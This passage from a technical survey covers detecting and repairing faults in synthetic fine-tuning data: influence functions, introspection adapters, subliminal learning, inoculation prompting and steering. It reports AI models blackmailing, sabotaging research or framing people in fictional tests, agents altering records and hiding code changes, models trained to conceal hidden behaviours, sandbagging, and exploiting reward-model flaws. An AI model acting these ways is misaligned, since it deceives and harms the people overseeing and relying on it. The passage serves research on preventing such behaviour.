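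A second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* was less favourable. For each of 12 recent facts, the team trained models on two datasets built around the same false version. One came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The researchers removed both sets of instructions before training. The first dataset produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both datasets had higher projections than truthful controls on the directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but the two were about equal. The projections therefore showed that the data was false, but not which version would do more damage.

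Filters that read the text did worse at finding the false facts. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset and a judge model at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A measurement on the trained models did track the damage. The more strongly a model still represented the true fact internally while stating the false one, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 for the first kind of dataset on one set of questions. This measurement requires training a test model on the data, and the team made it on only two model families.

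Developers can also use trait directions to monitor a student during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts seven directions from the model before training, using 300 activations for each, and measures every saved checkpoint along them. A developer could stop training when a trait starts to rise, or continue and use the direction to steer against it.

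Fine-tuned models can share a drift in their activations, which complicates this kind of comparison. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of a model on different traits and found that a drift common to all of them accounted for about half the size of each copy's movement in activations. All 276 pairs of movements pointed in broadly the same direction, even for traits that looked like opposites in behaviour. Subtracting the movement of a control student should remove much of this drift. The paper also found that only one of six groups of related behaviours reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict, so it would be unwise to treat a low reading on one trait as evidence about others that usually accompany it.

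All these methods measure traits that somebody chose in advance, and even a list of 53 traits can omit the one that matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations before and after training, which requires no such list. An AI agent could use the difference to work out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. The study used models with a narrow training objective, which may leave unusually clear traces. One small fault in a dataset covering thousands of subjects would be much harder to find.

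### Tracing a behaviour back to training items

Once a test student has a fault, the developer needs to know which items caused it. The most direct method is to remove one item, retrain, and repeat, but for 10,000 items that means 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. For a training item *z* and a test example, the standard definition, which appears in *TraceNAS* (2026), amounts to

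$$I(z)=-\,\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The loss *L* is high when the model gives the text a low probability, and its gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. The Hessian *H* is a table of second derivatives that accounts for how the weights interact. *I*(*z*) is the rate at which the test loss changes as item *z* gets more weight in training. If the test example is an unwanted response, an item with a strongly negative *I*(*z*) made that response more likely.

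For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) adds that the Hessians of neural networks can't be inverted exactly and that approximations still require a lot of computation at scale. It also cites evidence that influence reflects not only similar wording but also shared steps of reasoning, which a text search could not find.

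Gradient-based methods compare gradients directly, without using the Hessian. If training on an item would change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the unwanted response, the item may have contributed to that response. LESS, one such method, shrinks each gradient to 8,192 numbers so that it can compare hundreds of thousands of items.

Xiao and Aranguri compared LESS with two alternatives on a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refuses a harmful request when it appears alone but sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". This behavior appeared during training on 378,341 preference pairs. Twenty language models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. In many of the suspect pairs, the request was harmful, and the preferred answer complied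 while the rejected one refused.

Their own method resembles the projection difference. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's to get the direction in which the pair pushes the student. They calculate a similar difference between complying and refusing responses to 150 prompts that trigger the fault, and rank the pairs by how closely the two directions match. The third method has a judge model score how toxic each answer is, then ranks pairs by the preferred answer's score minus the other's.

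To test the rankings, the researchers removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. The model trained with no pairs removed gave harmful responses to 7.6% of the test prompts.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | Harmful after removing 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients (LESS) | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
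| Judge model | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The gradient and judge rankings were better for the highest-ranked pairs, where removing less than 1% of the data halved the problem. The activation ranking did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. Random removal gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about a point may come from retraining and aren't a good reason to prefer one method. The judge did well partly because this fault is visible in the text. If no judge could recognise a fault, only the gradient and activation rankings would be available.

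The $30 also excludes the work of finding the 150 prompts that triggered the fault. The team wrote 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the extra instruction, from the model before and after preference training. If they sampled 100 for every combination of prompt, instruction setting and model, that makes 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

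The ranking also helped identify suspect source models, since some of the 20 wrote far more than their share of the preferred answers in the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair from the four most over-represented source models reduced harmful responses to 2.3% with the activation ranking, and to 1.2% with a variant that scored each pair by its best match among the 150 prompts. Removing a source model's pairs also discards its good answers, but accuracy on mathematics problems was maintained in this test.

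Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that attribution normally starts from a known behaviour, so it can't screen data before anyone has trained on it. Xiao and Aranguri partly avoid this problem by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping those that match. From the groups, they found that the model had learned from preference training to put headings in bold, give long replies to short greetings, and comply with some harmful requests. A person still had to interpret the groups, and the method needs the model from both before and after training. They haven't tested it on supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected answer to subtract, but the model's own response could be subtracted instead, as in the projection difference.

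### Having the student describe what it learned

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe its own behaviour, but not reliably. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes these descriptions more accurate. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to each have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter across all the copies so that each copy would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached. A final stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

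The adapter can then be attached to any new model fine-tuned from the same base. The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

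Another test is more relevant to data that nobody can read. The researchers trained nine models on encrypted conversations that taught them to comply with encrypted harmful requests. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs, although the reports never mentioned the encryption.

The adapter gets a less complete account from a model that has learned many things at once. One model had 52 related behaviours, all aimed at exploiting flaws in a reward model. Over 100 questions, it reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but even with the adapter it never stated the underlying aim.

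False reports are the main obstacle to using adapters on training data. Shenoy and colleagues say that the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training set that the model doesn't have, particularly when the model has no implanted behaviour. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the adapter reported sandbagging or something like it in 33.0% of responses from two models that sandbagged and 15.8% from similar models that didn't. If a developer initially thought there was a 10% chance of the fault, one such report would raise that to only about 19%. The reports are better treated as suggestions for what to count in the data or test in the student.

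Adapters also work less well when the test student is small. Among Qwen3 models, accuracy on behaviours similar to those in training rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. On AuditBench behaviours, a 14-billion-parameter model reached only about 10%. The large initial cost makes sense for a developer who will fine-tune the same large base model many times.

### Subliminal learning

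In some cases the training text contains no sign of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a generator a preference, for example for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only number sequences remained, then fine-tuned a student on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

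Filtering the data by meaning can't remove the trait, because there is nothing about owls in the lists of numbers. The effect also occurs with worked reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, reasoning that looks aligned can make a student misaligned if a misaligned model wrote it. The effect depends on the generator and the student having the same base model or closely related ones. A plausible reason is that the generator's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and that this change depends on its particular weights. A student that starts from similar weights would then move toward the generator as it learns to reproduce those choices.

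*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measured this movement by comparing the direction that a trait prompt adds to the generator's activations with the direction in which the student's activations changed. The two became steadily more alike over the first 1,000 training steps, but the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a generator with a neutral prompt. So the student seems to acquire much the same internal direction that produced the trait in the generator, and a developer who suspects a particular trait can check whether the student's activations have moved in that direction.

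Blocking the transfer is harder. *A balloon effect* (2026) found that a hidden trait can move to another channel when researchers ban the first. Interfering with the components that put the trait into the generator's output reduced the transfer by 46% to 52%, compared with interfering with a random set of the same size. That result comes from one pair of models and one type of data.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that ordinary-looking synthetic text can pass on social biases as well.

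Because of subliminal learning, at least one test student should share the real student's base model. A small model from another family may learn nothing from the numbers, which would make the data look safe. It also makes sense to test the generator for unwanted traits before it writes any data, since the traits come from it. Choosing a generator with an unrelated base model should reduce the risk, but the developer would still need to test the student.

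### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's account of its goblin case is a rare public description of how a large company traced a systematic error through its training process. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no base rate, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

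With GPT-5.4 the habit became more obvious, and the company looked at where the mentions came from. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. The rate of mentions under this personality was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

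This concentration ruled out a general trend in the training text as the main cause, but the prompt itself could have explained it. With help from Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI then compared outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

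This still didn't explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, even though the reward applied only when it was present. Model outputs from reinforcement learning were also used in later supervised fine-tuning, so the habit could pass to the next model. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the original search terms would have missed. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

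The evidence that the reward contributed to the habit is good, because the comparison held the task constant and the pattern recurred across datasets. The contribution of the reused outputs is less certain and can't be measured, because OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with the habit having spread through training.

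OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that mentioned them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins while testing that model in Codex, so the company added an instruction against them to the developer prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model's weights.

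## Repairing data that has already been generated

The simplest repair for a finished dataset is deletion, which OpenAI used when it removed the items that mentioned goblins. A developer can also change how much each item counts in training (reweighting), correct its label (relabelling), have a model revise its text (rewriting), or generate different items to take its place (replacement). Each repair suits a different kind of fault and can introduce new faults.

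| Repair | Fault it suits | Main cost | New fault it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Bad items the student can do without | Good content in the deleted items | Gaps in coverage |
| Reweight | The right kinds of item in the wrong proportions | A smaller effective sample | More of any fault in the items that gain weight |
| Relabel | Sound text with a wrong label | A reliable way to find the wrong labels | Right labels changed to wrong ones |
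| Rewrite | Useful items with bad wording or reasoning | A model call for every item | The rewriting model's habits in every item |
| Replace | Missing kinds of item, or faults throughout | Generating and checking new data | Whatever faults the new prompt produces |

Suppose the grammar dataset has 3,000 sentences that are chatty and faulty, 2,000 that are formal and faulty, and 5,000 that are formal and correct. The student can learn that a chatty tone means a mistake. Deleting the chatty sentences removes this link, but then only 29% of the sentences are faulty instead of half, and the student never sees chatty text. Reweighting can't help, because there are no chatty, correct sentences to give more weight to, and relabeling can't help, because the labels are already right.

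Rewriting works better here. A model corrects the mistakes in 1,500 chatty sentences, and a program inserts mistakes into 1,500 of the correct formal ones. Once the verdicts and reasons match the new text, half the sentences in each tone are faulty. However, the model may also make the chatty sentences more formal while correcting them. Every remaining chatty sentence would then be faulty, so the developer needs to measure tone again after the rewrite.

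### Reweighting and the effective sample

Suppose the specification requires 10% of the users in 10,000 conversations to be engineers, but 80% are. The weight for each group is its target share divided by its actual share, which gives 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for engineers and 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 for everyone else. Training multiplies the loss on each conversation by its weight, so engineers' conversations carry 10% of the total weight.

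The price is a smaller effective sample, which the standard formula puts at

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{8{,}000\times0.125^2+2{,}000\times4.5^2}\approx 2{,}460$$

That is barely more than the 2,222 conversations that would remain if the developer deleted engineers' conversations at random until they made up 10%. The formula is exact for estimating an average from independent items, so it is only a rough guide to how much a student learns. But 90% of the weight is on 2,000 conversations, so any faults in them gain weight too. If 10% of those conversations open with "Hi there" and none of the engineers' do, reweighting raises the greeting's share from 2% to 9%.

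Generating new conversations may therefore be better. The developer could keep 1,000 of the engineers' conversations and all 2,000 of the others, then generate 7,000 more with users in other occupations. Reweighting makes more sense when the imbalance is mild. If 20% of the users were engineers, the weights would be 0.5 and 1.125, and the effective sample size would still be about 9,410.

### Deleting or relabelling with an imperfect check

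Suppose 5,000 sentences have the verdict "correct", but 200 of them are comma splices that should have the verdict "faulty". A check that flags 95% of the comma splices and 4% of the other sentences would flag 190 comma splices and 192 sound sentences.

If the developer changes the verdict on everything flagged, the number of wrong labels goes from 200 to 202. Most of the comma splices now have the right verdict, but 192 correct sentences are labelled "faulty". Those sentences probably share a feature that triggered the check, such as a comma after an opening clause ("When the rain stopped, we left"). The student could then learn to reject that construction, which would replace one systematic error with another.

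A poor check does less harm with deletion, because wrongly deleting a sound sentence loses only one example. Here deletion leaves just ten wrong labels. But if the generator never labels a comma splice correctly, those ten are the only comma splices left, and all of them train the model toward the wrong verdict.

The best option in this case is to have a person read the 382 flagged sentences, which takes about six and a half hours at a minute each, and relabel only the real comma splices. Each relabeled sentence also needs a new reason to match its new verdict.

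### Anthropic's comparison of three repairs

Kutasov and colleagues compared filtering, better responses and a different kind of data as ways to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's harmful actions in three fictional tests. The tests tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A judge model then filtered out responses in which the assistant acted unethically. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining responses lowered the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses in reinforcement learning worked even less well. The team believes this model's scores were a poor measure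 of good behaviour in such situations.

Kutasov and colleagues then sampled responses with an additional instruction in the system prompt, filtered them in the same way, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. These responses also declined the bait, but they discussed the ethics of the situation as well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A shorter summary by the same researchers describes this as rewriting the responses, but their full account describes sampling new ones.

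Finally, they tried the "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Bait scenarios, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Bait scenarios, sampled with the best instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
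| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic describes the difficult-advice set as 28 times more efficient, which matches a comparison with the 85-million-token set. Compared with the smaller set that reached 3%, it is about 10 times more efficient.

These results don't establish that ethical deliberation caused the improvement. The added instruction may also have changed the length, tone and detail of the responses, and no dataset contained equally long responses that reasoned about something other than ethics. The team ruled out the number of examples as an explanation by cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and getting similar results. The difficult-advice set differs in more ways, including its subject, its prompts, who faces the dilemma, and a final step in which Claude rewrote each response.

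The clearest evidence for rewriting is that, without that final step, the advice scenarios only lowered the rate from the original 22% to 19%. Those responses had already been sampled with part of the constitution in the system prompt, so an added instruction, which had worked well on the bait scenarios, evidently did much less here.

None of these experiments repaired a dataset with known bad items. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the harmful actions came mainly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tool use. Deleting or relabelling existing conversations could not have filled that gap.

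The results in the table also overstate how much training on the bait scenarios fixed. It didn't reduce misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on difficult advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on bait scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A later study from Anthropic describes other failures by AI agents in simulated deployments, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

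### Unlearning an overused format

Sometimes a developer finds the fault only after an expensive training run. The developer can then use unlearning to try to remove the fault from the trained model instead of from the data. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used unlearning on a model that had overfitted to the format of questions and answers.

The researchers started with a model of 2 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, 2% of which were question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 38.1% to 47.3%. But after fine-tuning for chat, it met every requirement in 24.0% of the instructions in the FollowBench test, compared with 27.6% for a chat model without the extra training. The researchers attribute the lower score to the uniform format of the pairs.

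To undo the damage, they trained the model further on a loss with three parts:

$$L=-w_1\sum_{\text{synthetic}}\ln(1-p)\;-\;w_2\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\ln p\;+\;w_3\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}\,\|\,\text{now})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual token. The first part of the loss lowers the probability of the synthetic text. This part can't go below zero, whereas the older approach of reversing the usual loss has no lower limit and can diverge. The second part keeps the model predicting ordinary text well, and the third penalises changes in its predictions for that text.

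Unlearning with 1 billion tokens of the synthetic data raised the FollowBench score to 27.9%, whereas training on another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text had raised it only to 25.2%. The MMLU score was unaffected, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 16.6% to 11.5%, lower than before the model had seen any of the synthetic pairs. That loss almost disappeared after fine-tuning for chat. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one small model and the FollowBench gain was about four points.

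Later work shows why the method suits format better than false content. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) warns that unlearning with question-answer pairs built from a fixed template can suppress the wording but leave the information intact, so that a small paraphrase brings it back. This doesn't matter if the wording is the fault, but a model trained to forget a wrong admission score may still give it when the question is phrased differently. The paper's remedy is to generate many rephrasings of each statement that the model should forget.

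Choosing a suitable format from the start avoids the problem. Kutasov and colleagues converted several sets of documents about Claude's constitution into questions and answers, and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination. The team suspects that training on new facts in chat form can teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

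### Inoculation prompting

If the data can't be cleaned, a developer can try to stop the student from learning the fault during training. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction that asks for the fault. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) came up with the idea independently, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

In the grammar dataset, the developer would add "Treat comma splices as correct" to every training prompt, leave the wrong verdicts unchanged, and omit the instruction when using the student. Suppose that before training, the student calls a comma splice correct with a probability of 10% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss on that verdict, −ln *p*, is 2.3 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already makes the wrong verdict likely, training should do little to change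 how the student judges comma splices in general, but it also doesn't teach the student the right verdict.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one test, they trained Qwen 2 7B on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It could still learn syntax and how to follow instructions from the flawed examples.

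Another test used an accidental link like the one between chatty tone and mistakes. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others had a score of 0 to 2. The team trained Llama 3 8B on these reviews and tested it on reviews with the link reversed. The best inoculation prompt, which described the link, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named a different subject, such as food, helped much less.

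Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They also trained models on three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code, that cause broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They also found early signs that the method reduces subliminal learning, where the data has no visible fault to delete.

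To use inoculation prompts, the developer must be able to describe the fault but doesn't need to know which items are bad. Wichers and colleagues added the prompts to clean data as well and found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. Prompts that bring out the fault most strongly before training tend to work best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model ignored all the prompts before training, so the prompts couldn't be ranked this way.

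Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in a mathematics task much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. The protection may also weaken with longer training. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of those two also complied with more harmful requests in general.

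An inoculated student may still show the fault in response to certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment, even though it didn't ask for anything harmful. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method whose training prompts used an invented word to describe an environment. After fine-tuning on risky advice, cues such as "in quarantine mode" affected how often the model misbehaved, although none contained the invented word. The cues had made no difference before fine-tuning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared a stratified version with the ordinary method, using six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The stratified version had lower average leakage in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

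An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues tested the opposite case, and its result fits the same explanation. Placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more. An instruction that makes good behaviour less likely leaves more for training to change.

### Steering against a trait during training

Preventative steering uses a trait direction instead of an instruction. To keep a student from learning flattery, for example, the developer adds a multiple of the flattery direction to its activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends. The added vector already pushes the model toward flattery, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change its weights as much.

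The usual argument for the method is that it preserves general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also affects how often models refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that taught flattery or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the trained models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The table gives the results at full strength, along with the share of harmful HarmBench requests that each model complied with.

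| Model | Trait | Trait remaining | Harmful compliance without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flattery | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Flattery | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

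In five of the six cases, more than half of the trait remained. Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This unintended change was an improvement in this case, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and steering counteracted that. But steering against flattery made Llama slightly less safe on HarmBench.

MMLU scores and coherence stayed nearly constant, so they did not reveal these shifts. A single safety test could also have been misleading. The larger Qwen model trained on flattery showed no change on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

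### Faults that a prompt can't bring out

Inoculation prompting is unreliable when the student doesn't show the fault when instructed to. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the instruction with an adapter. They train this adapter on data that shows only the fault, then keep it attached and fixed while a second adapter learns from the real training data. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

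They compared the methods in three situations where a prompt fails: an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech that the model refuses to write, and a model not trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Preventative steering worked in two of the three situations, and the adapters worked in all three. The adapters also left fewer and weaker unintended triggers for the fault than inoculation prompting did.

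Across the team's nine test cases, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering did. Two more complex versions preserved more but suppressed less. The results are too uncertain to show how much better any of the adapters is than the older methods. Riché and colleagues also cite a case in which inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90% in a company's actual reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from models exploiting flaws in their scoring. They warn that in reinforcement learning the inoculation instruction can lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies.

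The adapter needs its own dataset of examples with the fault, which a language model can generate. In one test, a language model rewrote 5,000 ordinary answers to add misaligned content. For the grammar dataset, the developer could collect comma splices, label them all "correct", and train the first adapter only on those.

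## Changing the generator automatically

Repairing a finished dataset doesn't change the generator, so the next batch will have the same faults. A person can edit the prompt again, but software can do much of this work. A program can choose what each item is about, and a language model can revise the prompt's wording. The developer can also train the generator on a reward.

### Drawing attributes at random

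A generator has no access to its other calls, so it tends to return to the same few subjects. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tested a simple remedy called AttrPrompt in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. With their plain prompt, they told ChatGPT to act as a news writer and produce a *New York Times* article on a given topic. AttrPrompt adds a subtopic, length, writing style and location, and a program draws new values for these on every call.

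ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and people picked the best ones. Some subtopics fitted more than one topic. For "economy", ChatGPT proposed the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which could equally belong to "international business". The team had ChatGPT compare each subtopic with the five most similar topics, and removed subtopics that overlapped.

They then generated as many examples as each real training set contained, trained a small classifier on them, and tested it on real text:

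| Training data | News articles | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | StackExchange questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| Random attributes, all subtopics | 80.4% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| Random attributes, overlapping subtopics removed | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| Real data | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

Random attributes needed only 5% of the generation budget to match the plain prompt's full dataset. Raising the temperature, which makes the generator's word choice more random, didn't significantly improve the plain prompt. Three existing methods for handling wrong labels added less than two points on news and Amazon reviews, and combining them with random attributes added another 4 to 10. On these tasks, lack of variety seems to have done more harm than wrong labels.

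No single setting was best. Accuracy usually fell when the team fixed one attribute and varied the rest. Combining the best value of each attribute into one fixed prompt gave significantly worse results than drawing the values at random.

The target proportions still need thought, as the location attribute shows. A classifier placed 68% of the news articles generated with the plain prompt in North America and 0.7% in Africa. But when people labelled 100 articles from each source, the real *New York Times* articles were mostly about North America too. Using random attributes made the locations roughly equally common, which is a correction only if the specification requires equal proportions.

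Drawing each attribute independently can also produce combinations that make no sense. One published example, for the topic "federal budget" and the location Asia, reports on a federal budget proposal in Tokyo, although Japan has no federal government. Another begins with "Op Eds", apparently copied from the style slot. The wording also changed less than the subjects. The news articles contained 21,400 different words, compared with 20,600 in articles from the plain prompt and 70,800 in real articles.

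In the grammar dataset, drawing tone and verdict independently would remove the link between chatty sentences and mistakes, as long as the generator follows the slots. Suppose half the calls specify a chatty tone and half specify a mistake, but in 20% of calls the generator doesn't follow the tone slot and returns to its old pattern of writing faulty sentences in a chatty tone and correct ones in a formal tone. Then 60% of the faulty sentences are chatty (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), and 40% of the correct ones are. A chatty sentence is still faulty 60% of the time, so the developer has to measure tone in the output.

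### Asking for several candidates at once

Drawing attributes works only for values somebody has listed. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, has the model produce the alternatives itself. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model writes several responses in one call and assigns each a probability, and a program then picks one at random using those probabilities. The guide attributes the lack of variety in model output to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text, so training a model on their preferences narrows the range of what it writes.

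The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a simple request for all the answers in one call, and measured what share of the possible answers the model covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the simple request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that gap seems to come from the prompt's layout, since GPT-4o covered 76.3% with the same layout but no probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% with the simple request and 89.3% with the original prompt.

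Sampling answers by the probabilities a model states can put its overused answers back into the training set. If a model lists five metaphors for time and assigns the river a probability of 0.6, a program that follows those weights will choose the river 60% of the time. The developer can instead keep the list and set the weights according to the specification. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would choose each answer.

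### Revising the prompt in a loop

Some faults have nothing to do with proportions and require different wording. A language model can take over the cycle of reading and editing that a person would otherwise carry out:

1. Generate a batch of items with the current prompt.
2. Score each item with a rule, a judge or the student's answers.
3. Give the low-scoring items to a language model and have it describe what is wrong with them.
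4. Have the model propose an edited prompt that addresses the description.
5. Generate and score a new batch from validation inputs that played no part in the edit, and keep the edit only if the score improves.
6. Repeat until the edits stop helping or the budget runs out.

Auto Evol-Instruct (2024) applied this kind of loop to prompts that rewrite instructions into harder ones. GEPA (2025) is a more general prompt optimiser that keeps several candidate prompts rather than only the one with the best average score. An agent can extend the same loop to the choice of data and training method. Each round tends to add requirements, so an automatic loop can also run into the limits of long prompts.

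Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, scored the problem generator by the student model's mistakes. They wanted harder versions of school mathematics problems for two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In each round, GPT-5-mini modified 16 problems, the student tried to solve the new versions, and a language model judged the results. The main criterion was that the student should get the answer wrong, but the judge also considered clarity and length. An existing tool, TextGrad, then used the judge's comments to edit the generator's prompt.

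This loop has no validation step. It replaces the prompt in every round and stops after a fixed number of rounds (4 for the smaller student, 10 for the larger) or once the student's accuracy falls below a threshold. The score therefore measures how hard the problems are, not whether they make better training data.

The team tested two versions of the loop. In one, GPT-5-mini edited the word problem directly and then solved it to supply the answer. In the other, it translated the original problem into a short program for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and modified the program according to the loop's prompt. SymPy then calculated the exact answer, and GPT-5-mini turned the new program back into a word problem. Code checks also rejected programs that failed to run, lacked a unique answer or had grown by more than half.

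### One prompt before and after

The loop for word problems began with the instruction "Modify this problem". One of the final prompts for the smaller student is well over a hundred words long. Its main parts correspond closely to the scoring criteria:

| Requirement in the revised prompt | Probable origin |
|---|---|
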